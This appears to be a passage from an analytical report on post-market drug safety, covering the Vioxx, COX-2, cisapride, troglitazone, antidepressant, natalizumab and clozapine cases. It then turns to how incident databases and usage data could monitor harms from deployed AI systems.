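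Lexchin found that the share of Canadian drugs later withdrawn barely changed, from 3.9% of those approved in 1990–1994 to 4.4% of those approved in 2005–2009. Reports of suspected harm rose about ninefold between 1998 and 2011, while prescriptions only doubled. If monitoring had improved, it should have caught a larger share of dangerous drugs, so a level withdrawal rate would mean that Canada was approving fewer of them. Lexchin suggested the opposite, that approval standards might have slipped. The newest drugs had also had the least time to be withdrawn, which could hide a rise in the rate. Only five of the drugs approved in 2005–2009 were withdrawn, and the confidence interval for their withdrawal rate runs from 0.6% to 8.2%, so the data cannot show whether approval standards changed.

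Downing's team found more safety events among drugs with accelerated approval, drugs approved close to the FDA's deadline, biologics and psychiatric drugs, according to *Significant Safety Events Found in a Third of FDA-Approved Drugs, Study Finds* (Brennan, 2017). The FDA may have known too little about these drugs when it approved them, or it may have watched them more closely afterwards. Mooghali and colleagues' data give some support to the second explanation. Of the 13 cancer drugs whose FDA-required follow-up studies included safety analyses, 12 had a later regulatory action, compared with 24 of the other 39. But the FDA may have asked for safety analyses of the drugs that already worried it, and the study had no comparison group of cancer drugs approved in the ordinary way.

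In Pharmacy Times' *Drug Safety Concerns Often Noted After Receiving FDA Approval*, Downing sees the number of new risks as a sign that the FDA takes monitoring seriously, but also notes that many patients use the drugs before the risks become clear.

The times are also hard to interpret, because the median of 4.2 years from approval to the first action includes the time it took for patients to be harmed, for someone to notice, for researchers to confirm the link and for the regulator to decide. Only the last of these stages shows how quickly the regulator responds, and separating them requires the history of a particular drug.

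### Where the 64 months went

| Period | Length | What happened | What might have shortened it |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 1999 to June 2000 | 13 months | Merck completed VIGOR and sent the FDA the results | A trial of heart risk before approval |
| June 2000 to April 2002 | 22 months | The FDA took 8 months to bring the results to its advisers, then negotiated the label for 14 | Power to order a label change |
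| April 2002 to September 2004 | 29 months | Vioxx stayed on sale with the new label until APPROVe showed harm | An earlier heart trial, or a lower burden of proof for restricting high doses |

Faster regulators could have shortened the first 13 months only slightly, because the FDA had the results about three months after VIGOR ended. The signal would have come sooner only if Merck had studied heart risk before launch.

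For the next 22 months, by contrast, the FDA already had the VIGOR results. In 2001, its safety staff also reviewed spontaneous reports of heart problems in Vioxx users, but concluded that the reports could not establish a causal link because the users were often elderly and such problems are common at that age. The decision therefore depended on VIGOR. Janet Woodcock, a senior FDA official, told PBS that there was "very little evidence" for Merck's theory that naproxen had protected the heart. The FDA's advisers could not tell what had caused the difference between the two drugs, so the agency decided to put the results on the label with a precaution for patients at risk of heart disease.

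Merck and the FDA took from February 2001 to April 2002 to agree on the wording of the Vioxx label. Sandra Kweder, deputy director of the FDA's Office of New Drugs, described the negotiation to a Senate committee in March 2005. Each side rejected many of the other's proposals, The New York Times' *F.D.A. Official Admits ‘Lapses’ on Vioxx* (2005) reports. KFF Health News' *FDA Asks Congress for More Authority Over Prescription Drug Warning Labels* quotes her as saying, "We don't have the authority". CBS News' *FDA Seeks Specific Vioxx Power* quotes her calling the delay in getting the information onto the label "the lapse from my perspective".

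If the FDA had been able to order label changes, as it has since 2007, it could probably have saved most of those 14 months, but not the eight months before the advisory meeting. The law was also not the only obstacle, since Merck could have strengthened its own warning at any time. As a rough comparison, Canada's regulator worked under different laws and was no quicker. It issued its first serious warning about Vioxx on 19 April 2002, the same month as the American label change, though it may have been waiting for the FDA.

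The negotiation also produced a weaker result than it might have. Graham told the Senate that the new information did not go into the label's "Warnings" section and that the FDA should have banned the high-dose tablets at that point.

The last and longest period, 29 months, passed without a trial designed to measure heart risk. A trial begun in late 2000 could have produced results in 2002, but the FDA had little power to require one. In *Drug Safety* (2006), the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the FDA could require safety studies as a condition of approval only when it approved a drug early for a serious illness or when it relied on animal evidence because human trials were impossible or unethical. Neither condition applied to Vioxx. For other drugs the FDA depended on companies' promises, and GAO cited an estimate that companies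 completed 24% of studies after approval between 1991 and 2003.

By 2002, VIGOR and the Tennessee study both pointed to harm above 25 mg a day. If Merck had borne the burden of showing that long-term use at those doses was safe, the FDA could have stopped that use without new data and left the standard dose on sale. Patients would have lost little, because the label recommended 50 mg only for short-term pain. The benefit could have been large, since high doses accounted for almost half of the excess heart disease estimated from Merck's trials.

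The same rule would have been harder to defend for the standard dose because the placebo comparisons available in 2002 did not clearly show harm. A lower burden of proof also leads regulators to impose more restrictions that they later reverse, as the FDA largely did with rosiglitazone.

### Celecoxib and valdecoxib in April 2005

After Vioxx left the market, the FDA had to decide what to do about the two COX-2 inhibitors still on sale, Pfizer's celecoxib and valdecoxib. *Analysis and recommendations for Agency action regarding non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drugs*, a memo by senior FDA officials Jenkins and Seligman (2005), sets out the agency's reasoning. They recommended keeping celecoxib and removing valdecoxib, although the evidence of heart risk from long-term use was stronger for celecoxib.

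The table sets out the main considerations for those two drugs, for Vioxx and for ketorolac, an older NSAID that doctors can inject.

| Drug | Evidence of heart risk | Proven advantage | Other serious harm | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Celecoxib | 2.5 to 3.4 times the risk on placebo in one long trial, little or no increase in two others | None for serious bleeding | No distinctive one | Kept, with a boxed warning |
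| Valdecoxib | About twice the risk on placebo after heart bypass surgery; no long trials | None | Severe skin reactions, with seven reported deaths | FDA asked Pfizer to withdraw it |
| Vioxx | About twice the risk on placebo in APPROVe | Less serious stomach bleeding than naproxen | Possibly more high blood pressure and heart failure | Already withdrawn; a return would need FDA approval |
| Ketorolac | No long placebo-controlled trials | The only injectable NSAID for pain | More serious reactions after five days | Kept, with its existing boxed warning |

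Jenkins and Seligman first asked whether the drugs differed in heart risk. All three COX-2 inhibitors appeared to be more dangerous than placebo. But in large trials, COX-2 inhibitors had caused about as many heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths as the older drugs diclofenac or ibuprofen, so some of the older drugs were probably harmful too. The officials therefore treated the risk as common to all NSAIDs except aspirin. They recommended a boxed warning on every prescription NSAID and a ban on using them just after bypass surgery.

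If every drug in the class carried a similar risk, that risk was no reason to remove one and keep another. According to the memo, valdecoxib's heart risk alone would not have justified withdrawal, but the drug also caused skin reactions that could kill. These occurred after both short and long use, in patients with and without a known allergy to sulfa drugs, so doctors could not avoid them by choosing patients carefully. Ketorolac had serious risks too, but it was the only NSAID available to patients who could not swallow a painkiller, while patients on valdecoxib had more than 20 other NSAIDs to choose from.

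The officials treated the two drugs less evenly when they weighed benefits. Celecoxib had not been proven better than older NSAIDs at preventing serious bleeding; Vioxx was the only COX-2 inhibitor that had. The officials justified keeping celecoxib partly by the common belief that patients respond differently to different NSAIDs, though they admitted that no controlled trial supported it. The same belief was an equally good reason to keep valdecoxib. Practising rheumatologists on the FDA's advisory panel wanted to keep valdecoxib and let informed patients choose, and the panel had narrowly voted for continued sale. But the officials thought that, with so many alternatives available, one more option was worth too little to offset the deaths.

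The FDA also treated missing evidence differently than it had in 2001, when uncertainty about VIGOR led to a carefully balanced label for Vioxx. Nobody had run a long trial of valdecoxib, and the agency assumed that it was as risky as the other two drugs until proven otherwise. This assumption was more reasonable by 2005 because the agency had placebo-controlled evidence of harm from two related drugs. The first reason in the FDA's public notice was the lack of adequate data on valdecoxib's cardiovascular safety. Jenkins and Seligman wrote that the FDA could not wait years for studies that had not begun.

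The 2005 memo included a request for a long trial comparing celecoxib with naproxen and other drugs. In February 2014 the FDA brought the heart risks of NSAIDs back to the same two advisory committees. FDA's *Nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drugs and cardiovascular thrombotic risk* (2014) includes the memo among the briefing papers.

### How the FDA decided, and what has changed

GAO examined how the FDA had reached decisions about valdecoxib and three other drugs. The Office of New Drugs, which made the decisions, had 715 staff, and the Office of Drug Safety, which could only advise, had 106. GAO found no agreed criteria for which action to take or when, so decisions depended on the judgement of whoever reviewed the data. The safety office did not track its own recommendations or what happened to them, and some of its staff said their reports fell into a "black hole". The office and its predecessors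 had had eight directors in ten years.

The valdecoxib case shows how this could delay a warning. In March 2004, safety staff recommended a boxed warning because serious skin reactions were reported 8 to 13 times as often, relative to use, as with similar drugs. The Office of New Drugs disagreed and asked for more comparisons, first with a sulfa antibiotic and then with another arthritis drug, which had no reports of such reactions. The office changed its position in August, and the FDA announced the boxed warning in December, nine months after the recommendation.

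Decisions came faster when the offices agreed. In April 2001, a safety reviewer alerted the Office of New Drugs to deaths from muscle breakdown among patients taking the cholesterol drug Baycol, especially at the highest dose. Both offices were alarmed, and by July they had told the manufacturer they were considering a withdrawal of that dose. In August the company withdrew the drug altogether. With the heartburn drug Propulsid, the offices agreed on the danger but staff disagreed about the remedy. From September 1995, the label carried a boxed warning about disturbed heart rhythms. In 1997 some staff wanted to propose withdrawal, but the company did not stop ordinary sales until 2000.

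GAO's four case studies do not show that the FDA should always have followed its safety staff. In 2002 the staff recommended withdrawing the arthritis drug Arava because of liver failure. Their division director agreed, but the heads of the safety office and its parent office did not. A panel of senior officials, including managers from the Office of New Drugs and the Office of Drug Safety, thought Arava was the likely cause in only 2 of 16 cases. In 2003 outside advisers voted unanimously that the drug's benefits outweighed its risks, although the FDA had not let the safety staff present their analysis at the meeting. Arava stayed on sale with a stronger warning. GAO did not judge who was scientifically right about any of the four drugs, and it cautioned that they could not represent the FDA's work as a whole.

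The makers of all ten drugs withdrawn for safety reasons between 2000 and GAO's review formally chose to withdraw them, but "voluntary" can be a loose description. The valdecoxib memo recommended that the FDA begin formal proceedings to revoke the drug's approval if Pfizer refused to withdraw it.

According to GAO's follow-up on its proposals, Congress gave the FDA power to require studies in the 2007 law. That year the agency also began logging every significant safety issue in a tracking system, and in 2009 it published procedures for using it. By 2012 the renamed safety office had a prominent role in setting the agenda for advisers' discussions of safety problems.

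The FDA responded more weakly to two of GAO's criticisms. It never adopted its draft policy on major safety decisions, and in 2009 it said that changes to its procedures had made the draft irrelevant. GAO also recommended a more independent process for settling disputes between staff and managers. It lists that recommendation as implemented, though the FDA said in 2009 that its planned revisions would not make the process more independent.

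The new powers mainly speed up what happens after the FDA has made a decision. Gathering the evidence can still take as long as it did with Vioxx. For example, the eye warning on GLP-1 drugs took 28 months.

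## Whether warnings and restrictions change use and harm

A new warning protects patients only if doctors and patients act on it. Researchers usually judge a warning's effect by comparing medical records from before and after it was issued. They can't run a randomised trial because, as Soumerai, Penfold and colleagues point out in *Response to “Black Box Warning Did Not Cause Increased Suicides”*, a regulator cannot issue a national warning to a random sample of the population.

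### Measuring the effect of a warning

Comparing average use before and after a warning can mislead if use was already rising or falling. An interrupted time series avoids this by projecting the earlier trend forward and comparing it with what happened. Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini (2016), in *Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions*, describe the method, and a correction by Lopez Bernal and colleagues (2020) gives the basic model:

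Yₜ = β₀ + β₁T + β₂Xₜ + β₃(T − T₀)Xₜ

Yₜ is the outcome, such as prescriptions per month. T is the number of months since the start of the data, T₀ is the month of the warning, and Xₜ is 0 before the warning and 1 after it. β₀ is the starting level, β₁ is the trend before the warning, β₂ is the sudden change at the warning, and β₃ is the change in the trend.

Suppose doctors write 1,000 prescriptions a month for a drug, and the number grows by 10 each month. After 24 months, a warning immediately cuts monthly prescriptions by 100, and the number then falls by 5 each month. A year after the warning, doctors write 1,080 prescriptions a month, 21% below the 1,360 they would have written if the earlier trend had continued. But the monthly average for the year after the warning (1,110) is almost the same as for the two years before it (1,120), so someone comparing only these averages would see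 almost no effect.

The last term has to use time since the warning, T − T₀. If an analyst uses T instead, β₂ becomes the gap between the two trend lines at month 0, and the immediate drop of 100 in this example looks like a rise of 260.

Kontopantelis, Doran and colleagues (2015), in *Regression based quasi-experimental approach when randomisation is not an option*, call interrupted time series analysis arguably the "next best" method when researchers cannot randomise. It assumes that the old trend would have continued without the warning, which is often doubtful for medicines. If newspapers report a danger months before the label changes, doctors may already be prescribing less. The analyst then counts part of that fall as the existing trend and understates the response. If a rival drug is launched soon after the warning, patients switch to it, and the analyst overstates the response by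 attributing the whole drop to the warning.

Researchers can add a comparison group that the warning does not cover, but a well-publicised warning may affect that group too. Data from neighbouring months also tend to be similar, as *The use of segmented regression in analysing interrupted time series studies* explains, so researchers who treat the months as independent may mistake ordinary drift for an effect of the warning.

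### Cisapride

The heartburn drug cisapride (Propulsid) could cause fatal heart rhythm disturbances in people who had certain illnesses or took certain other medicines, such as the antibiotic erythromycin. In June 1998 the FDA added a statement to the boxed warning that these patients should not take cisapride, and the manufacturer wrote to doctors.

*Contraindicated use of cisapride* (Smalley, Shatin and colleagues, 2000) compared the year before this change with the year after it at two health plans and a state Medicaid programme. The label ruled out cisapride for 26%, 30% and 60% of the people taking it at the three sites before the change, and for 24%, 28% and 58% afterwards. There was little improvement even among new users, so doctors' reluctance to stop a drug that a patient already takes without trouble can't fully explain the result.

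The study compared only two years, so it could not rule out that contraindicated use would otherwise have risen. The number of users in the study also fell by about 10%, from 24,840 to 22,459. Doctors may have become warier of cisapride in general without becoming more selective about who took it.

Another study, described in Public Citizen's newsletter Worst Pills, Best Pills, found that 3.4% of 131,485 cisapride prescriptions overlapped with a medicine that the label ruled out. This figure is much lower than Smalley's, at least partly because it counts prescriptions instead of patients and leaves out illnesses that the label ruled out. In half of the overlapping cases, the same doctor had prescribed both drugs and so must have known about the other medicine.

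By the end of 1999, doctors and others had reported 341 serious rhythm disturbances with cisapride, including 80 deaths. According to its maker, Janssen (2000), about 85% occurred in patients with known risk factors, so perfect compliance with the label might have prevented most of them. The two-percentage-point fall in contraindicated use that Smalley and colleagues measured would have prevented only about 3% to 7% if total use had stayed the same.

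Janssen announced in March 2000 that it would stop ordinary sales of cisapride on 14 July, because label changes and education had not reduced the harm enough. The FDA (2000) said general prescription access posed "unacceptable risks". After July, patients could get the drug only through a research programme. To qualify, they had to have tried all standard treatments without success and passed blood tests and a heart tracing, which doctors repeated at intervals. Public Citizen objected to the months of continued sales in its *Letter Requesting Ban on Cisapride (Propulsid)*, citing reports of 23 more deaths since the start of the year.

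### Troglitazone

The diabetes drug troglitazone (Rezulin) went on sale in the United States in March 1997 and turned out to cause liver failure. In response, the FDA and the maker, Parke-Davis, advised regular blood tests for early signs of liver damage. They raised the recommended number of tests in the first year of treatment from six to eight and then to twelve.

David Graham, the FDA official who later studied Vioxx, and his colleagues measured how many patients had the tests. Worst Pills, Best Pills summarises their results in *More Evidence that Food and Drug Administration (FDA) Regulatory Actions Fail* (2001). The table compares these results with those of two other studies. *Impact of regulatory labeling for troglitazone and rosiglitazone on hepatic enzyme monitoring* (Cluxton, Li and colleagues, 2005) used Ohio Medicaid records, and *A Retrospective Review of Thiazolidinediones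 with Development of a Troglitazone Conversion Protocol* (Lindsey, Graham and McMurphy, 2003) used records from a veterans' hospital.

| Study | Tested before starting treatment, before any warning | Tested before starting treatment, after warnings | Had all the advised follow-up tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graham and colleagues | 15% | 44.6% | Under 5% |
| Cluxton and colleagues | Under 9% | About 26% at the peak | – |
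| Lindsey and colleagues | – | 40% | 6% |

The warnings changed what doctors did. In two of the studies, the share of patients tested before treatment roughly tripled. But most patients still went untested, and testing dropped off as treatment continued. In the last period Graham's team studied, 33.4% of patients had a test after one month and 13% after five months of continuous use. Even a careful doctor would find it hard to complete a schedule of twelve monthly tests. If each test had a 78% chance of being done, only one patient in 20 would get all twelve.

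The Ohio study also shows how the launch of a rival drug can make a warning's effect hard to measure. In June 1999, doctors received a fourth warning letter about troglitazone, and rosiglitazone, a similar drug, came on the market. Testing before treatment then fell from 26% to 18%. The stronger warning seems unlikely to have led doctors to test less, but its effect can't be separated from that of the launch.

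California Healthline's *REZULIN* reports that John Jenkins, an FDA official, said some of the liver failures linked to troglitazone had come on too suddenly for even monthly tests to prevent. By then the agency had linked the drug to at least 90 liver failures, including 63 deaths.

Low compliance was not the only reason for the withdrawal on 21 March 2000. A year earlier, the FDA's advisers had recommended keeping troglitazone for patients whose diabetes other drugs did not control. The FDA (2000) changed its position after up to nine months' experience with rosiglitazone and pioglitazone, which seemed to work as well with less danger to the liver. Once patients had those alternatives, there was little reason to keep a drug whose safety depended on tests that doctors rarely completed. (The FDA later restricted rosiglitazone over its heart risk.)

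### The antidepressant warning for young people

Doctors did too little in response to warnings about cisapride and troglitazone. Critics of the FDA's warning on antidepressants argue that doctors overreacted to it and stopped treating young people who needed help.

The FDA based its boxed warning for antidepressants on 24 short trials in more than 4,400 children and adolescents. Suicidal thoughts or behaviour occurred in 4% of those on antidepressants and 2% of those on placebo. Suicide is too rare for trials of this size to show whether the drugs increased it. The agency issued a first advisory in 2003, announced the boxed warning in October 2004 and extended it to young adults in 2007. It wanted doctors to watch young patients more closely while still treating them.

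In *Intended And Unintended Outcomes After FDA Pediatric Antidepressant Warnings* (2024), Stephen Soumerai and colleagues found 34 studies of what followed the warnings, 11 of which met their standards for limiting bias. Only one measured whether doctors watched patients more closely, and it found no evidence that they did. Several found that young people received less mental health care. The Hospitalist reports declines of 20% to 40% in visits to doctors about depression and 20% to 50% in antidepressant use. Drug poisonings and suicide deaths then rose markedly. Soumerai's team wants the FDA to replace the boxed warning with an ordinary one.

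Glen Spielmans and Peter Parry dispute the size of the fall in treatment reported in a 2014 study by Christine Lu and colleagues, according to Mad in America, a website critical of mainstream psychiatry. In that study, antidepressant treatment among children and adolescents fell by less than one percentage point between 2000 and 2010. This could still be a large relative decline, because few young people take these drugs. A fall from 3% to 2.4%, for example, is 0.6 percentage points but a fifth of all treatment.

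The small absolute change makes a large effect on the whole population harder to explain. Suppose suicide attempts among all young people rose by a fifth, and the increase came entirely from the 0.6% who went without antidepressants. Their yearly rate of attempts would have to rise by about 33 times the average young person's rate. It is hard to attribute so large an increase to losing a drug, even among depressed adolescents, whose risk is much higher than average. The warning is a more plausible cause if it also discouraged diagnosis, visits and psychotherapy, because that would have affected more people.

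The measure of suicide attempts is another weakness. Soumerai and colleagues used poisonings with psychotropic drugs (those that act on the mind) as a proxy, which can include accidents and misses attempts by other means. Suicide deaths are a clearer outcome but much rarer. Plöderl and Hengartner (2021), in *Effect of the FDA Black Box Suicidality Warnings for Antidepressants*, found no change in the trend of suicide rates among adolescents or young adults that suggested the warnings caused harm. Critics also note that suicide rates rose later, when antidepressant use was increasing again, though something else could have caused that rise.

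The evidence behind the warning has a similar problem. Dawson and Pies (2026), in *What Do Patient-Level Studies Tell Us About Antidepressants and Suicide Risk?*, object that "suicidality" combines mild suicidal thoughts with attempts that could kill, and that such thoughts predict suicide poorly. Spielmans, Spence-Sing and Parry (2020), in *Duty to Warn*, defend the warning and argue that a study finding no added risk with the antidepressant fluoxetine probably used an invalid measure of suicidality.

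Some of the warning's defenders helped to create it. Wayne Goodman chaired the advisory committee whose hearings led to the warning. In *Duty to Warn*, Goodman and Storch (2020) praise Spielmans and colleagues' paper but caution that most of the data are correlational. Tarek Hammad, lead author of the published analysis of the 24 trials, co-wrote a more recent defence, *In Defense of the Boxed Warning* (Stone, Mosholder and Hammad, 2026). It responds to an article by Khan and colleagues, who wanted to move the information to the label's ordinary warnings section.

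Dawson and Pies reviewed 13 studies published from 2005 to 2024, most of which used data on individual patients. They concluded that antidepressants protect adults overall and do not increase completed suicide in younger people. But these studies measured the effects of the drugs, not the effects of the warning. Their patient samples can also be skewed in opposite directions, since most company trials exclude actively suicidal people, while in ordinary practice the sickest patients are the most likely to get the drugs.

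There is stronger evidence that treatment fell than that suicides rose as a result. The effect on suicide is especially hard to test because the FDA acted in stages over four years, and analysts have to choose which stage separates the "before" period from the "after" period.

In October 2026 the UK regulator announced more prominent warnings of its own: a boxed warning in patients' leaflets, a card in or on the medicine box, and, from 2027, a safety leaflet for patients' first appointment about antidepressants (MHRA, 2026). It said the aim was "not to discourage use" and told patients not to stop treatment without speaking to a health professional. Warning patients and their families directly makes sense for this risk, because they are more likely than a doctor to notice a change between appointments. Newspaper coverage will partly determine whether the UK avoids the fall in treatment seen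 in the United States.

### Natalizumab and control at the point of treatment

Natalizumab, an infusion for multiple sclerosis, returned to the market under conditions much stricter than a warning. The FDA approved it in November 2004 based on one-year results from two trials. Its maker, Biogen Idec, withdrew it in February 2005 after three patients developed progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy (PML), a brain infection, and two died. *Anti-Integrin Therapy for Multiple Sclerosis* explains that the JC virus causes PML when it reactivates in people with weakened immunity. Natalizumab affects the movement of immune cells that normally control the virus.

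After a review of everyone who had taken natalizumab in trials, the FDA allowed it back in June 2006 for relapsing multiple sclerosis, under a restricted-use programme called TOUCH. *Melanoma complicating treatment with natalizumab for multiple sclerosis* sets out its main requirements:

1. Doctors register before they may prescribe the drug, and agree to the programme's conditions. They must be able to diagnose and manage PML or refer patients to someone who can.
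2. Before an infusion, staff at the infusion centre give the patient a guide to the risks, complete a checklist and confirm that the prescriber has cleared the treatment.
3. The doctor examines the patient three and six months after the first infusion, and every six months after that.
4. Every six months the doctor decides whether the patient should continue.
5. Doctors report any PML, other opportunistic infections and deaths to the maker.

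Staff can refuse to give the infusion if a step is missing. This is the important difference from troglitazone, whose patients could collect more tablets even if no one had tested their liver.

Unlike spontaneous reports, registration also records how many people have received natalizumab and for how long, so researchers can compare those who develop PML with those who do not. Monitoring after the drug's return identified three risk factors: antibodies to the JC virus, longer treatment and previous use of drugs that suppress the immune system. Doctors could then give each patient an estimate of their own risk, which would not have been possible from the three original cases.

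The programme did not eliminate PML. *Risk of Progressive Multifocal Leukoencephalopathy in Multiple Sclerosis Patient Treated With Natalizumab* reports a worldwide incidence of 4.08 per 1,000 patients (confidence interval 3.80 to 4.36), with 70% to 75% of those who developed PML surviving. An interval that narrow implies roughly 800 cases among 200,000 patients. How many more cases there would have been without the programme is unknown, because there was no comparable group of American patients outside it. In *The TOUCH program and natalizumab*, Avasarala (2016) argued that the programme had a fundamental flaw in protecting patients.

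### The fentanyl and clozapine programmes

Programmes with binding conditions are now common for risky drugs. *Physician experiences with and perceptions of risk evaluation and mitigation strategy programs* reports that 63 drugs or drug classes had a REMS in May 2023, and 59 of those had binding conditions. It describes the evidence on the programmes' effectiveness as mixed. The health department's inspector general had questioned their effectiveness in 2013.

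One of these programmes covered fast-acting fentanyl products, strong opioids that patients absorb through the lining of the mouth or nose. The FDA approved them only for sudden surges of pain in cancer patients already taking opioids regularly. A dose can stop the breathing of someone whose body has not adapted to opioids. *Association of a Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy Program With Transmucosal Fentanyl* used an interrupted time series of Medicare prescriptions to test the programme's effect. Total prescribing fell temporarily. The share of prescriptions going to patients with no known opioid tolerance fell and stayed lower, and the share going to patients without cancer may also have fallen for a time.

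The lasting fall among patients without opioid tolerance is encouraging, since they were most at risk. But the programme began in 2012, the year American opioid prescribing peaked overall, so growing caution about opioids could explain part of the change. The study also shows that insurance records could identify unsuitable prescriptions. Requiring doctors to enrol and sign a form does not stop these prescriptions unless someone checks the records and can refuse supply.

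The FDA concluded that its programme for clozapine had become too strict. Clozapine is the only drug it has approved for schizophrenia that other medicines fail to control, but it can destroy the white blood cells that fight infection. *Physician Experiences With and Perspectives on Clozapine Prescribing* reports that soon after the drug's launch in Finland, 18 of 2,000 patients developed this condition and eight died. The FDA approved clozapine in 1989 on condition that patients had weekly blood tests. In 2015 it put all manufacturers' versions under a single programme, which required certified doctors and pharmacies to report a patient's blood count before the pharmacy could supply the drug.

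Missing paperwork could therefore interrupt treatment. At a joint meeting in November 2024, the FDA's advisers heard that delays had led to worse symptoms, hospital stays and some suicide attempts. They voted 14 to 1 to end the requirements, according to *Clozapine and Regulatory Inertia*. On 24 February 2025, the FDA stopped expecting doctors, pharmacies and patients to take part, and it formally ended the programme that June.

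The timing of the risk also weakened the case for strict control. *Discontinuation of the Clozapine Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy* reports that the risk is highest in the first month and minimal after a year. In one large cohort, testing every three months after the first year carried no greater risk than monthly testing. The FDA still recommends blood tests, but a late result no longer blocks the next supply.

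The 2015 programme was probably not the main reason that so few people took clozapine, because use was already low before it began. About 30% of people with schizophrenia have the form that resists other treatment, yet by the late 2000s, in 44 states, fewer than 10% of all patients with the illness were taking clozapine. Doctors' fear of the side effect and the burden of testing must have mattered too, and both remain. The experience with troglitazone is a reason to watch whether testing continues now that it is voluntary, although clozapine's prescribers, unlike troglitazone's, have had more than 30 years to make it routine.

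### When a warning is enough

Warnings seem better at reducing how often doctors prescribe a drug than at getting them to prescribe it more carefully. After the antidepressant warning, use fell, but the only study of monitoring found no increase in it. Cisapride use also fell somewhat after its warning, but the share of users for whom the drug was unsuitable hardly changed. A warning is therefore a reasonable choice when patients have good alternatives and would lose little if doctors prescribed the drug less. It also suits harms that patients can recognise and act on themselves, such as the sudden loss of vision linked to GLP-1 drugs.

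Controlled access is easier to justify when the harm is severe, a check can prevent much of it, and some patients have no good substitute for the drug. The check should come just before the patient receives the drug, and whoever does it must be able to withhold the drug. If the check cannot prevent the harm and safer drugs exist, as with troglitazone in 2000, withdrawal is the better choice.

Controls also need an end date or regular review, because the risk may fall while the burden stays the same. The FDA could have kept clozapine testing compulsory for the first year, when almost all of the danger occurs, and made it voluntary afterwards. That would have removed most of the burden on long-term patients without relying on every doctor to remember the early tests.

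## Field data on deployed AI systems

Researchers could measure the effect of the cisapride and troglitazone warnings because insurers had records of who took the drugs. Few people outside AI companies have comparable records for a chatbot or a hiring tool. Outsiders learn about harms mainly from news stories and complaints, and usually only the company that offers the system knows how many people use it.

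In *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024) made an early case for governments to collect and link data on which products and industries use AI models, how people use those products, and what harm follows. One of their examples was the FDA, which connects doctors' observations with data on whole populations. They suggested that governments start by asking companies for basic figures, such as the number of users and the total volume of use. Companies may consider these figures commercially sensitive. If anyone can download a model, people can run copies on their own computers, so there may be no single company to ask.

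The table compares the main kinds of field data with their nearest medical counterparts.

| Field data | Medical counterpart | Detects well | Tends to miss | Is exposure known? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public incident databases | Published case reports | New or striking harms, including harm to people who never used the system | Minor, private or routine harms | Rarely |
| Users' reports to a provider | Spontaneous reports | Problems that users notice and blame on the system | Errors that users believe | Usually only to the provider |
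| The provider's usage logs | Patient and insurance records | Patterns of use, and changes after an update | What happens after the conversation ends | Yes, but usually only to the provider |
| Tests after release | Trials after approval | Specific failures under controlled conditions | Situations that nobody thought to test | Testers know how many tests they ran, but not how often users meet the same situation |

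### Why 200 reports can mean different things

Suppose 200 people report that a chatbot encouraged them to stop taking a prescribed medicine. That is 200 reports per million users if the chatbot has 1 million users, but only 2 per million if it has 100 million. Neither figure is the risk to a user, because many people who come to harm never report it:

reports = users × share of users harmed × share of those harmed who report

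The table uses invented numbers to show what can change the count.

| Situation | Users | Users harmed | Share of them who report | Reports | Reports per million users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small chatbot | 1 million | 2,000 | 10% | 200 | 200 |
| Large chatbot | 100 million | 2,000 | 10% | 200 | 2 |
| Large chatbot after a news story | 100 million | 2,000 | 20% | 400 | 4 |
| Large chatbot after its user base doubles | 200 million | 4,000 | 10% | 400 | 2 |
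| Large chatbot after an update doubles the risk | 100 million | 4,000 | 10% | 400 | 4 |

A news story, a larger user base and a harmful update each double the number of reports about the large chatbot. If the number of users is known, growth can be recognised because the rate stays at 2 reports per million users. The news story and the harmful update both raise the rate to 4 per million, so user counts can't be used to distinguish them.

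The provider could tell whether publicity or a harmful update caused a rise in reports by checking when the harms happened. Publicity prompts people to report old harms, as it did with Vioxx (stimulated reporting), whereas a harmful update causes new ones. The provider could also compare random samples of conversations from before and after the publicity. If 20 in a million conversations contained the dangerous advice beforehand, a real doubling of the risk would raise that to about 40, while publicity alone would leave it near 20.

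The number of users can also be the wrong measure of exposure. If the small chatbot's users each have 100 conversations a month and the large chatbot's users each have one, both systems handle 100 million conversations a month. With 200 reports each, they have the same rate of reports per conversation.

### Public incident databases

The AI Incident Database (AIID) is crowdsourced, largely from news stories. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives its size in October 2025 as 1,200 incidents, with 5,300 reports about them. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, runs a similar monitor based on news coverage. Both are more like a collection of published case reports than like FAERS, the FDA's database, because most events are included only if a journalist thought them worth covering.

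Definitions of an AI incident vary. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) notes that AIID includes near misses, while the OECD's definition covers only actual harm. There is also no agreed rule for whether a fault that affects thousands of people is one incident or thousands. FAERS uses a single medical dictionary, but AIID hosts several competing classification schemes. Sidhu and colleagues found that none covers the whole database, which makes it hard to look for disproportionality.

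Publicity directly affects these counts, and the databases can generate it themselves. In 2026 an AIID blog post called fraud using deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio) "a default business model". Abraham and colleagues recount that four days later *The Guardian* ran a headline attributing a similar claim to a "study". Such coverage could easily lead people to submit more cases.

### Sorting incidents into epidemic phases

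Health agencies have a similar problem early in an epidemic, when case counts depend on how many people get tested and how quickly laboratories report. They often respond by judging which phase the epidemic has reached instead of estimating its exact size. Abraham and colleagues adapted this approach to AI, with six phases for each type of incident:

1. No evidenced occurrence
2. Rare occurrence
3. Rapid expansion, with no effective controls
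4. Endemic and unmitigated, with a steady, high rate
5. Endemic and mitigated, with a lower rate and less severe harm
6. Rare and mitigated

The method corrects the counts for late reporting, divides them by a measure of exposure, adjusts for media attention, and then assigns a phase to each month. Each phase is meant to guide the response, which ranges from closer monitoring to compulsory reporting and audits.

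The team tested the method on driverless cars because the data on them are unusually good. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) requires companies testing these cars to report collisions within ten days and their total mileage every year. Over 85 months, AIID recorded between zero and four incidents a month, while the DMV recorded up to 22 collisions a month. The two series were only very weakly correlated (0.123, where 1 would be perfect). The phases assigned from each source matched in 15.3% of months, against 9.7% expected by chance.

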